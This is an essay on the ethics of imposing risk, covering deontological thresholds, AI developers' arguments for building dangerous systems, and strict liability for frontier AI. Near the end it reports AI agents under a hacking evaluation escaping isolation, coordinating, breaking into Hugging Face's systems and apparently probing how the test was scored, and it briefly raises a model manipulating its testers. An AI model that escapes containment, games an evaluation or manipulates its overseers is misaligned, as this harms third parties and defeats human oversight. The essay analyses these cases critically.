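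Tenenbaum accepts that a series of acts can be wrong even if each act in it is permissible. He describes an office worker who brings his dog to work, where one colleague has an allergy that would endanger her only if she were stuck in a lift with the dog. On an ordinary day, the chance of that is negligible. If the worker becomes the lift operator and brings the dog every day, an accident becomes likely, and he can no longer call it a tragic coincidence. Since he knows about the whole series, he must judge it as well as each day's act. This is plausible, but it does not tell him exactly which days to leave the dog at home.

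Seth Lazar takes a position between these views. According to Tenenbaum, Lazar lets probabilities affect deontological duties but treats a good expected result as sufficient, not necessary, for an act to be permissible. An act that fails the calculation might then be permissible for some other reason. This makes the theory more flexible, but it means the calculation alone can never show that a risk is wrong.

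Discounting has a further difficulty when nobody knows whose right is at stake. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, a blog post, presents a case from a paper by Kacper Kowalczyk. A train is about to kill two people on a track, and pushing a third off a footbridge would stop it. All three are inside suitcases, and nobody knows who is where. Each person has a one in three chance of surviving if nobody pushes and a two in three chance if somebody does. Yet the push is still certain to kill someone, so the discounted rights add up to one full right:

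3 × ⅓ × 1,000 = 1,000 lives.

The calculation forbids an act that doubles everyone's chance of survival. A deontologist could make an exception for the push because it improves each person's prospects, but the push would then become wrong once the suitcases were opened, whoever turned out to be on the bridge. Ex ante contractualists faced the same problem in Rüger's case of the hostages in opaque boxes.

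### What an override requires

A right can be overridden only if infringing it would save enough lives and is also necessary. In Smith's version of the drug case, the man has no time to ask his neighbour or to get the medicine elsewhere. If a pharmacy across the road were open, he would still need the drug but would not need to take hers. The harm overrides her right only because respecting that right would let the harm happen, which would not be so if the pharmacy were open.

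When some infringement is unavoidable, the agent must choose the mildest one that will work. The man may take the dose he needs but not the neighbour's whole supply, because the rest would not help to save him. The same condition applies to risks, even very small ones. Tenenbaum compares two life-saving pills, one with bad side effects in one case in a million and the other with bad side effects in two cases in a million. Giving a patient the riskier pill may be wrong because the safer one is available.

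The benefit must be probable as well as large. Suppose that killing someone had a one in a million chance of saving two billion people. The expected benefit would be 2,000 lives, twice the illustrative override threshold, but the victim would almost certainly die for nothing. Without this condition, anyone who could describe a terrible enough disaster could claim permission to kill, which is the same problem as in Pascal's mugging. The probability need not be very high. If Janik had a 40% chance of saving several million people, it would be strange to make him wait for better odds. But he should have evidence that the plan will work, since the bystander will be harmed even if it fails.

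Another condition is that the agent should not have created the danger. This stops Janik from pulling a thousandth person into danger to make killing permissible, and it stops people from creating emergencies and then citing them as excuses. It matters for AI developers who say they must build dangerous systems before a rival does, if their own work helps to drive the race. But the condition cannot be absolute. If Janik had set the bombs himself and then repented, the millions in danger would be no less innocent, and he should probably still save them. He could not, however, use the rescue to justify having set the bombs. Anyone judging his conduct should consider all of it, including the point at which he could have avoided the emergency.

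Finally, the agent owes a debt afterwards, as the man who took the drug does. The emergency explains why his neighbour had to lose the medicine, but not why she should go uncompensated. The debt also gives people who claim an emergency a reason to make sure it is real. Janik cannot repay the bystander he killed, but Johnson expects him to try to memorialise the bystander, and Janik could also support the bystander's family.

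## Building dangerous AI to avert a greater danger

Janik can save millions of people only by killing someone else, whereas AI developers who appeal to an emergency usually claim that a dangerous system would make everyone safer, including the people it endangers.

1. If the developer builds nothing, people face a serious danger anyway.
2. If it builds its system, the total danger to them is smaller, even counting the danger from the system itself.
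3. The developer has no less dangerous way to achieve the same reduction.
4. An agent may impose a risk on people when this is the least dangerous way to reduce the total danger they face.
5. Therefore, the developer may build the system.

The greater danger might be AI built by less careful companies, another catastrophe such as nuclear war, or ordinary death from ageing and disease.

### A careful developer among careless ones

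The *total risk* is the chance that any company's AI causes a catastrophe. A developer's *marginal risk* is the difference it makes to that total. Suppose that several companies together have a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that a more careful developer is deciding whether to join them. Its own system would carry a 2% risk. But it would also take customers from its rivals and show them better safety methods, which would lower their combined risk to 7%. If only one system can cause the catastrophe, the risks add up, and the new total is

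2% + 7% = 9%.

With eight billion people alive, expected deaths fall from 800 million to 720 million. The developer lowers total risk by one percentage point, so it passes a test based on total risk.

The developer may still fail a test of what its own actions do to people. Its system accounts for 160 million expected deaths, while the change in its rivals' behaviour prevents 240 million, so it saves three lives for every two it takes. If killing an innocent person requires saving a thousand others, as in the illustration used for Janik, the developer falls short by a factor of more than 600.

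A defender can reply that the override threshold protects people from being sacrificed for others, and that nobody is sacrificed here because each person's own chance of dying falls from 10% to 9%. A doctor may give an unconscious patient an operation that carries a 2% risk of death if it lowers his overall risk by one percentage point, and nobody would require her to save a thousand lives to justify it. This is a good reply, and an ex ante contractualist could accept it. But the doctor may not operate on a patient who is awake and refuses, even if refusing is bad for him. The public can also consent or refuse, and the developer has not asked it. A single refusal cannot veto a project that affects everyone, so the lack of consent does not rule the project out, but the lower total risk does not fully justify it either.

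Entry reduces total risk only if the developer's own risk is smaller than the fall in its rivals' risk, which is three points in the example.

| Case | Developer's risk | Rivals' risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer stays out | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| It enters and its estimates are right | 2% | 7% | 9% |
| Its system is twice as dangerous as it thought | 4% | 7% | 11% |
| Its rivals adopt few of its safety methods | 2% | 9% | 11% |
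| Its rivals speed up to compete with it | 2% | 12% | 14% |

An error of just over one percentage point reverses the conclusion, and the executives' estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ by 15 points. Although the developer can test its own system, no test can show what its rivals would have done if it had stayed out.

### What developers say about their reasons

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives a version of this argument as the reason Anthropic exists. He thinks that abstaining would deprive people of the benefits of AI or leave authoritarian governments in control of it, but that rushing would be reckless. The company therefore sought a middle way, aiming to succeed commercially and make AI companies compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

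Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk originally did not depend on what its rivals did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* changed this in February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says the company cannot commit to following those recommendations alone. The stated reason is that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who saw no sense in unilateral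 commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had reached a dangerous level. Governments had acted slowly, and some of the safeguards Anthropic would need later might be impossible for one company to provide. For example, the research organisation RAND had judged the strongest standard of protection against theft by states "currently not possible". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal account of the change, adds that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

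In its new policy, Anthropic uses the term *marginal risk analysis* for the argument that the risks from its systems are relatively lower in view of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If such an analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, in addition to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. The company must also describe its competitors' capabilities and safeguards, and say what it has done to encourage regulation. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small.

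These rules are useful because they stop a small marginal risk from hiding a large absolute one. The word "unavoidably" is more doubtful, because the rivals whose risks Anthropic cannot avoid could avoid creating them, and governments could regulate all the companies.

According to an appendix, Anthropic will delay as needed if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments of that kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, still has an appendix on competitors.

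This commitment to delay follows from the argument, since a developer far ahead of everyone else cannot say that others are about to build the same thing. But it applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence about its competitors. If people have a right against the risk, the company should instead need clear evidence before it goes ahead.

OpenAI has made similar conditional promises. In its 2018 charter, it said that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI announces the change publicly and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Häggström quotes Altman as saying in 2019, more fatalistically, that "technology happens because it is possible".

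That remark suggests a weaker argument than Anthropic's. If someone else would build the same system just as dangerously, a developer that builds it doesn't add to the total danger, but it doesn't protect anybody. An arms dealer whose competitor would make the sale anyway is in the same position. To show that building the system protects people, the argument must also establish that someone else would build it more dangerously.

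The philosopher Joe Carlsmith conceded much of the objection when he explained in November 2025 why he was joining Anthropic. He thought that AI had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, that Anthropic might play an important part in this, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He still took the job, to work on the character of the company's model, Claude. His position is consistent, because someone can oppose a company's power to endanger people and still help it use that power more safely. But this is a better defense of an employee who makes a system safer than of the company that decides to build it.

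### Protection from other catastrophes

In *Should GPT exist?*, Scott Aaronson defines the Faust parameter as the highest probability of existential catastrophe someone would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He says his own "might be as high as 0.02". Häggström reported that Aaronson would accept a 2% risk of extinction because AI might save humanity from other dangers, which is not the reason the post gives.

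Knowledge of that kind would be valuable, but it doesn't avert a danger, so the figure is not part of an argument from emergency. Many people would also not risk their children's lives to find out what came before the Big Bang, and a developer who takes that risk imposes it on them as well.

The argument about protection comes from a second post, Aaronson's *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, which he wrote while working on safety at OpenAI. He puts the chance that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction at about 2%. He thinks it is about as likely, or perhaps more likely, to play a central part in saving humanity. Even before AI, he thought the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, from nuclear war, climate change or something else, was far above 2%. He concludes that research should proceed with extreme caution.

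If the two probabilities are equal, the chance of rescue only cancels the chance of ruin. McCarthy's rule, which requires the good to sufficiently outweigh the burden, would then forbid the risk, and so would any override threshold above one life saved for each life taken. Aaronson's argument therefore depends mostly on his suggestion that the chance of rescue is "maybe even a higher one."

Aaronson has a better argument against treating refusal as the safe choice. Opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s thought they were protecting the world from meltdowns, but they made reactors more expensive and so increased the world's dependence on fossil fuels. He also asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electricity or cars. Neither comparison involves a technology whose inventors thought it might kill everyone, but the first shows that forgoing a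 technology can leave people in greater danger.

The alternatives also include building the same technology later. Suppose that other catastrophes have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, or about 10% in a century, and that a successful AI would remove this risk. Launching now at a 2% risk is much better than never launching. But if ten years of safety work would reduce the AI risk to 0.5%, waiting would carry a total risk of only about

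10 × 0.1% + 0.5% = 1.5%.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) models this trade-off and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It also implies that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. A developer that justifies building dangerous AI as protection therefore has to show both that AI would reduce the other dangers and that waiting would not reduce the total risk further.

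### Ageing and disease as the greater danger

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during the operation but will soon die without it. He rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette because a player is safe if he puts the gun down. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill most of them and reverse ageing.

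In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeded, everyone would have the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. Even if success added only 20 years, the limit would be one in three. Bostrom considers only people alive now, so the loss of future generations does not count.

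He then allows for waiting while safety improves. In this model, people have about a 2.5% chance of dying from something else during each year of delay, so waiting is worthwhile only while it reduces the AI risk by roughly that much or more each year. If the remaining AI risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch under his formula is when it is down to about 19%. If the risk halves every year, the best time is when it reaches about 3.4%. Valuing distant years less, or giving less weight to each additional year of a long life, usually lengthens the wait. Bostrom's summary is "swift to harbor, slow to berth": developers should reach the capability quickly and then perhaps pause before using it fully, because at that stage they can study the actual system.

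Bostrom says that his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself support any policy. A reply under the online version describes the paper's focus on existing people as perhaps one component of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, however, Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

For a defender of rights, the trouble is already visible in the simple model. Bostrom notes that one could replace the probability that everyone dies with the expected fraction of the population that dies. Suppose, then, that a launch were certain to kill a random 97% of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be

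0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years,

which is two years more than without the launch. The model would approve, although almost nobody would think that anyone had the right to do this. Increasing people's life expectancy is therefore not enough to make a risk permissible.

The comparison with surgery also leaves out the patient's decision. A person with heart disease chooses the operation for himself, and the patient in the next bed may choose differently. With superintelligence, one surgeon operates on everybody at once, and they all survive or die together. Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and secure, and he adds that giving priority to the worst off would favour launching sooner. Someone with months to live does have a strong complaint against delay, but a healthy ten-year-old could wait decades for a safer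 operation.

### How far developers created the danger

AI developers helped create the danger from careless rivals, whereas nobody created ageing and most developers did nothing to cause the risk of nuclear war. Häggström describes how the leading companies arose from mutual distrust. Google's DeepMind set out to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but did not trust DeepMind, and later the founders of Anthropic and xAI did not trust OpenAI. Each new company could say it was more careful than the last, but it also gave the others another competitor to outrun. Aaronson recalls friends asking him whether OpenAI had endangered the world by joining Microsoft and provoking Google into a race.

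People who helped create a danger still have reasons to reduce it, as Janik's case showed. If Anthropic's founding sped up the race, its staff may still do more good by staying than by leaving. But they cannot use the present race to justify the decision to join it, and the company should be willing to give up more of its profits to slow the race.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk from building AI depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can look inside them and whether they will hold a model back, so it is not like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He is surely right, and this makes the argument from emergency harder to use. If the 2% in the example is partly the developer's choice, the developer cannot defend that figure by pointing to the 10%. It has to show that it could not have reduced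 its own risk to 1% by spending more or going slower without losing its good influence on its rivals.

### When every rival makes the same argument

Suppose that five companies each impose a 2% risk, for a total of 10%. Each believes that if it left, a less careful competitor would take its place and impose 3%. Each can then say truthfully that staying keeps the total at 10% instead of 11%. Yet if all five stopped and nobody replaced them, the total would be zero. Each company's argument is sound when applied to its own departure, but by acting on it, the five companies help to maintain the danger that each cites as its excuse.

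Häggström compares this with always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. He insists that "if we don't do it, then someone else will" explains a company's behaviour without excusing it. The argument is even weaker in many real cases, because the companies cannot all be more careful than one another, so at least some of those that claim to be lowering the total risk must be wrong.

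A company may still be right that stopping alone would make things worse. In that case, it owes the public an effort to make it possible for it and its rivals to stop together. It could promise to stop if its rivals did, let outsiders verify that it kept this promise, and support laws that would bind it as well as them.

### Coordination as a gentler option

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought that even an extra year or two to work on safety could greatly reduce the risk, but he did not ask for a halt. Under his plan, companies in democratic countries would coordinate first, and authoritarian governments would be included only later. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman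 said OpenAI would join Anthropic in admitting outside evaluators, and that Elon Musk suggested companies could withhold new capabilities from the public while research continued.

These statements weaken the argument's third premise, that there is no less dangerous way to reduce the total risk. The heads of the main rivals now say that a slower pace would be safer and that they would support it. A company that agreed with them and still raced ahead would have little basis for claiming that its rivals' speed was unavoidable.

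It is less clear whether governments will cooperate. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China so that it does not overtake the United States during a slowdown, which gives Beijing a reason to doubt that his proposal is about safety.

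Bostrom warns that a pause could also backfire. It might move development to less scrupulous countries or into military programmes, or chips and algorithms might improve so much during the pause that AI would advance explosively once it ended. He finds a pause more attractive if the leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months.

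The necessity condition requires a developer to take whatever smaller steps are available, such as delaying a release while it has a lead, but not to wait for a treaty that may never come. Withholding a model from the public is another such step, although Häggström points out that even testing a model means deploying it inside the company, where it could manipulate its testers.

### Who judges the danger, and who would be saved

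Unlike the doctor in the earlier example, who does not profit from overestimating the patient's illness, a developer profits from overestimating its rivals' recklessness and underestimating its own. Approval by Anthropic's board and trust is a check on its chief executive, but both bodies are part of the company's own governance. Its policy also provides for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, but requires them only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

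Evaluators with an employee's access could judge how dangerous a developer's system is much better than the public could. They would be less able to judge the claim that the developer's rivals would have been worse without it, because that depends on other companies' plans. A government could compare evidence from all the companies, and could also stop the rivals whose conduct is supposed to make the risk necessary.

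When a developer builds dangerous AI to protect people from careless rivals, the people it endangers are at least the same people it hopes to protect. This makes the argument fairer than Leona's plan to kill one patient to save five others. The same is true when the aim is to prevent a nuclear war that would kill everyone. When the aim is to cure ageing, the risks and benefits are much less evenly matched. Everyone would bear the risk of the launch, but an early launch would most benefit people who could not wait and who could get the new treatments. A healthy child in a country without good hospitals would take the same risk as a dying billionaire, but would gain less from the hurry and might not receive the cure.

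## Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

The man who took his neighbour's drug to save his life was right to take it, but he owed her a replacement. *Tort law*, under which injured people sue for compensation, imposes a similar duty for a few dangerous activities. For example, a builder may lawfully blast rock near a row of houses but has to pay for any walls the blasting cracks.

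Most accidents fall under *negligence*, a rule that makes people pay for harm they cause only if they failed to take reasonable care. In the United States, a careful driver who hits a cyclist usually owes nothing. Under *strict liability*, people who cause harm have to pay for it even if they took all reasonable care.

### From a flooded mine to a general rule

Around 1860, John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks had a reservoir built for their mill in Lancashire, above disused mine workings. The engineer and contractor noticed old shafts full of rubbish but did not take proper care over them. When the reservoir filled, water broke through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. The mill owners had left the work to professionals and knew nothing of the danger, so they had not been careless themselves.

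They still had to pay, because the House of Lords, in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), adopted a rule that Mr Justice Blackburn had stated in the court below. Anyone who, for his own purposes, brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". Blackburn thought the rule was just, since the mine owner had done nothing wrong and would have suffered no loss if his neighbours had not brought the water onto their land. Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land. If the water had collected on their land naturally, the mine owner would have had to protect himself.

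American courts often take their version of the rule from the *Restatements*, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, though they do not have to follow them. Section 519 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts makes anyone who carries on an "abnormally dangerous activity" liable for the resulting harm, even if they took the utmost care. It covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. When distant blasting frightened a farmer's mink into killing their young, the farmer could not use the rule, because blasting is dangerous for other reasons.

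Section 520 lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous:

1. there is a high degree of risk of some harm;
2. the harm is likely to be great;
3. reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk;
4. the activity is not a matter of common usage;
5. the activity is inappropriate to the place where it happens;
6. its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

In 2010, section 20 of the Restatement (Third) replaced this list with two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be one of common usage. Dropping the sixth factor makes sense if the duty to pay is a condition of doing something permissible. An activity's value may be a reason to allow it, but it does not explain why the neighbours should bear the cost of its accidents.

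### Blasting and a leaking tank car

Blasting is the standard example of an abnormally dangerous activity. In November 1962, contractors building a tunnel set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from Ann Spano's garage in Brooklyn. In the resulting New York case, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability*, a trial judge awarded her about $4,400 for the building and $329 to a man whose car was inside, though neither had tried to prove that the contractors were careless.

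Since 1893, New York had required proof of fault for blasting damage unless the blast threw rocks or other material onto the property. The judges who made that rule feared that strict liability would stop owners from improving their land. The state's highest court dropped the requirement in 1969. Spano wanted compensation, not an end to the blasting, so the only question was whether Spano or the contractors should bear the cost. The contractors blamed the damage on poor maintenance, and since strict liability still requires proof of causation, a lower court had to consider whether the blast was responsible.

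In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), by contrast, the court rejected strict liability. In January 1979, workers at a rail yard near Chicago found acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, gushing from a tank car. About a quarter of its 20,000 gallons escaped, and the clean-up cost the railway $981,022.75. The railway sued the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical, arguing that sending it through a large city was abnormally dangerous.

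Judge Richard Posner disagreed. He reasoned that the leak must have come from somebody's failure to maintain or inspect the car, since acrylonitrile does not corrode valves, and that the threat of a negligence suit is enough to prevent such failures. Strict liability is useful against accidents that care cannot prevent, because it gives people a reason to move the activity, do less of it or replace it with something safer. Posner's example was a balloonist who came down in a New York vegetable garden in 1822, followed by a crowd that trampled the plants. The balloonist could not choose where to land, however careful he was, but he could have flown somewhere else. Trains could not avoid Chicago so easily, because the railway network runs through big cities.

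Posner also held that abnormal danger is a property of activities, not substances. Acrylonitrile ranked only 53rd among 125 hazardous materials that railways commonly carried, so a ruling against its manufacturer would also have applied to the manufacturers of at least 52 others.

### Why careful people should pay

Posner was asking which rule would best control accidents, and Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives a full defence of that economic approach. Suppose a careful hunter values a trip at $50, and each trip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an injury worth $1 million. The expected harm is

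1/10,000 × $1,000,000 = $100.

Under negligence, he pays nothing as long as he is careful, so he goes. Under strict liability, he expects to pay $100 and stays at home. Strict liability also encourages precautions that a court could not easily check. A construction firm might replace an ageing crane because it would have to pay for any accident, even if no victim could prove that the old crane was unsafe.

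Shavell therefore thinks the common-usage test is a mistake. It lets a court hold someone strictly liable for a dangerous activity if he is the only person in town who does it, but not if half the town does it, although the total harm is then much greater. Almost 18 million Americans hunted with firearms in 2015, which helps keep hunting under the negligence rule. Shavell found no other country that uses the test and traces it to the advisers who drafted the first Restatement in 1938.

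The economic view does not depend on a right against imposed risk. If the hunter paid his $100 to the treasury before each trip, he would have the same reason to stay at home, even though an injured walker would get nothing. An economist can favour paying victims because it gives them a motive to sue, but this reason rests on their usefulness to the system and does not imply that anyone owes them anything.

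George Fletcher's *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) bases liability on how much risk the two parties impose on each other and on whether the person who caused the harm has an excuse. Two pilots flying near each other create similar risks for one another, so neither has a claim merely because of the danger. But a pilot endangers the people below far more than they endanger him, so he should pay if his plane falls on a house. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1986), a later note on the paper, Fletcher called this approach Kantian and contrasted it with a utilitarian standard of reasonableness.

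Reciprocity explains why drivers are not strictly liable to each other, but not why they are also not strictly liable to pedestrians, who hardly endanger them. Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason for the reciprocity rule. He argues that two other considerations override it: how far either party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. Someone who gets free water from a reservoir and chose to build directly below it, when there was a safe site on the hill, has a weaker claim than the mine owner, even though neither endangers the reservoir's owner.

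Slavny's second consideration is close to Hansson's idea of a fair exchange. Keating (2001) puts this consideration at the centre of tort law, which he sees as mainly a way of sharing the burdens and benefits of risky activities. In his view, a company that profits from an activity should not leave the cost of accidents with whoever is nearby. Keating concludes that strict liability is generally fairer than negligence, and his argument would extend strict liability well beyond blasting.

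The best-known support for the view that someone can permissibly infringe a right and still owe compensation comes from the Supreme Court of Minnesota's decision in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910). When the steamship *Reynolds* finished unloading at Duluth, the wind was at 50 miles per hour and rising, and no tug could reach the ship. The crew kept it tied to the dock and replaced each rope that frayed, while the waves threw the ship against the dock and did $500 of damage. The court thought the crew had acted sensibly but made the shipowner pay, because they had saved the ship "at the expense of the dock". It compared them to a starving man who may take food but should pay for it when he can.

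The same judges said that the shipowner would have owed nothing if the ropes had snapped without negligence and the ship had drifted into another dock. *Vincent* therefore covers people who knowingly damage someone's property to save their own. Spano's case seems closer to that of the snapped ropes, since the contractors did not set out to damage her garage. One of the two dissenting judges thought that even the damage done by the *Reynolds* was an unavoidable accident, and that anyone who rents out a dock accepts that risk.

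To extend the reasoning to blasting, we have to say that exposing the neighbours to danger itself infringed their rights. McCarthy's Risk Thesis implies this. Under his Natural Lottery Rule, the blaster compensates the neighbours by guaranteeing to pay if harm occurs, and strict liability is the legal form of that guarantee. McCarthy's view recognises a right against imposed risk more directly than its rivals do. Fletcher's, for example, recognises only a right to payment after a particular kind of risk has caused harm.

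McCarthy's right also covers careful driving, but the law gives most victims of careful drivers no such guarantee. Reciprocity could justify this between drivers, who impose risks on each other, whereas Spano imposed no comparable risk on the contractors. But the law treats pedestrians unfairly unless they benefit enough from traffic in other ways.

### Whether frontier AI is abnormally dangerous

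Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to apply these rules to advanced AI. He argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that the law should treat frontier AI development "like housing wild animals or blasting dynamite".

A court would first have to find a highly significant risk that remains after reasonable care. There is no record of AI catastrophes comparable to the long record of walls cracked by blasting, but developers would still have difficulty disputing the risk. A company that claims careful work makes its systems safe can follow Posner and argue that negligence liability is enough, but if something then goes wrong, a court may infer that the company was careless. A company that says nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe has nearly conceded that the risk remains after reasonable care. Chief executives who have publicly put the chance of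 catastrophe at 10 or 25% would also struggle to deny that it was foreseeable.

The second condition, that the activity is not common, may be the harder one for victims to meet. Shavell reports that an activity can count as common even if a single company carries it on, provided it is pervasive in the community, as a gas network is. A developer could argue that its AI service is also pervasive, since hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. The best answer uses Posner's point about activities. Asking a chatbot for a recipe is common, but only a few companies train systems that can break into computer networks. If courts accepted the developer's description, a company could strengthen its legal position by putting a dangerous system into more products, which would be as perverse as rewarding the polluter for choosing the river over the pond.

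The rules for animals suggest another test, which depends on the kind of animal and what its owner knew. Under the Restatement (Third), the owner of a wild animal is strictly liable for physical harm it causes, while the owner of a farm animal is strictly liable only if he had reason to know it was unusually dangerous for its kind. In a 2015 Washington case, a ram that had seemed friendly for a month attacked a man and broke five of his ribs. The court refused to impose strict liability because the owner did not know that this ram was abnormally dangerous and the law does not class rams in general as abnormally dangerous.

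An AI system that behaves well in every test and then does something destructive resembles the ram. Still, the rule for wild animals is a better starting point than the lenient rule for farm animals, which the system's developer would prefer. The law is lenient toward a farmer who had no warning because people have kept farm animals for thousands of years and know roughly what they do. Nobody has that experience with a new AI system. Even under the farm-animal rule, the leniency would end once a developer had seen its systems do serious harm.

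### What a court would ask about the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI had such a warning in July 2026, when AI agents it was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

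The facts fit Blackburn's language well. For its own purposes, OpenAI had gathered something likely to do mischief if it escaped, and it did escape. A modern American court would still begin with negligence. It would ask how the agents got out, whether a reasonable laboratory would have cut every connection to the internet, and why OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to discover its source. If better isolation would have prevented the intrusion, Posner would see no need for strict liability, just as he saw none in the case of a tank car with a broken lid.

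Hugging Face could answer that the test resembled the balloon flight more than the tank car. Perhaps no ordinary precaution will reliably contain more than a thousand capable agents that a developer has set to work on hacking. The developer could still use fewer agents, choose weaker ones or run the test on machines with no outside connection, and strict liability encourages such changes to an activity and its location.

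Even if the court agreed, Hugging Face might lose a strict-liability claim because section 20 covers only physical harm. Copied files, exposed passwords and the wages of staff who investigate a break-in are mostly economic losses. Hugging Face would then have to prove carelessness or rely on other laws, even though everyone accepts that OpenAI's agents carried out the intrusion. This limit would not matter if agents shut down a hospital's equipment and patients died.

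### The law on AI harm

Legislatures can settle these questions without waiting for judges. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* points out that a state could instruct its courts to apply strict liability to specified AI harms. For example, a bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 proposed to make developers strictly liable for certain injuries that their models cause to non-users, who had done least to accept the risk.

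California first considered limiting AI developers' liability instead. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the original bill, under which a developer could defeat a claim for injury or property damage by showing that a private body had certified its AI. The only exception was intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies. The committee warned that immunity reduces the incentive to take care and forces injured people to absorb losses they are not responsible for. According to BillTrack50 (2025), a later version gave certified developers only a presumption that they had taken reasonable care, which a victim could rebut.

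The final law, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, contains neither protection. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives its text. By January 2028, a state agency must set up a system for designating expert auditors, but no developer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Failing to meet those standards does not by itself create liability.

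Under the first version, a certifier's finding that a risk was acceptable would have barred claims by people the system later injured. Under the final law, the same finding is evidence that the developer was careful. It could help defeat a negligence claim but would not defeat a strict liability claim, because care is no defence to one.

Proposals in the US Congress have been just as divided. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue developers under federal law for harm caused by defective AI systems. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced that June, would instead protect developers from some lawsuits if they published specified information about their models.

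*Product liability*, the law on defective goods, is another route, and the common-usage test does not apply to it. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed parts of a product-liability claim to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, after the death of a 14-year-old user. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product where the claim concerned its design. The ruling did not establish that the company was liable.

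The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it. The proposal would have reformed negligence law by making fault and causation easier to prove, but would not have imposed strict liability. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further in that victims need not prove fault. It expressly covers software, including AI, and lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

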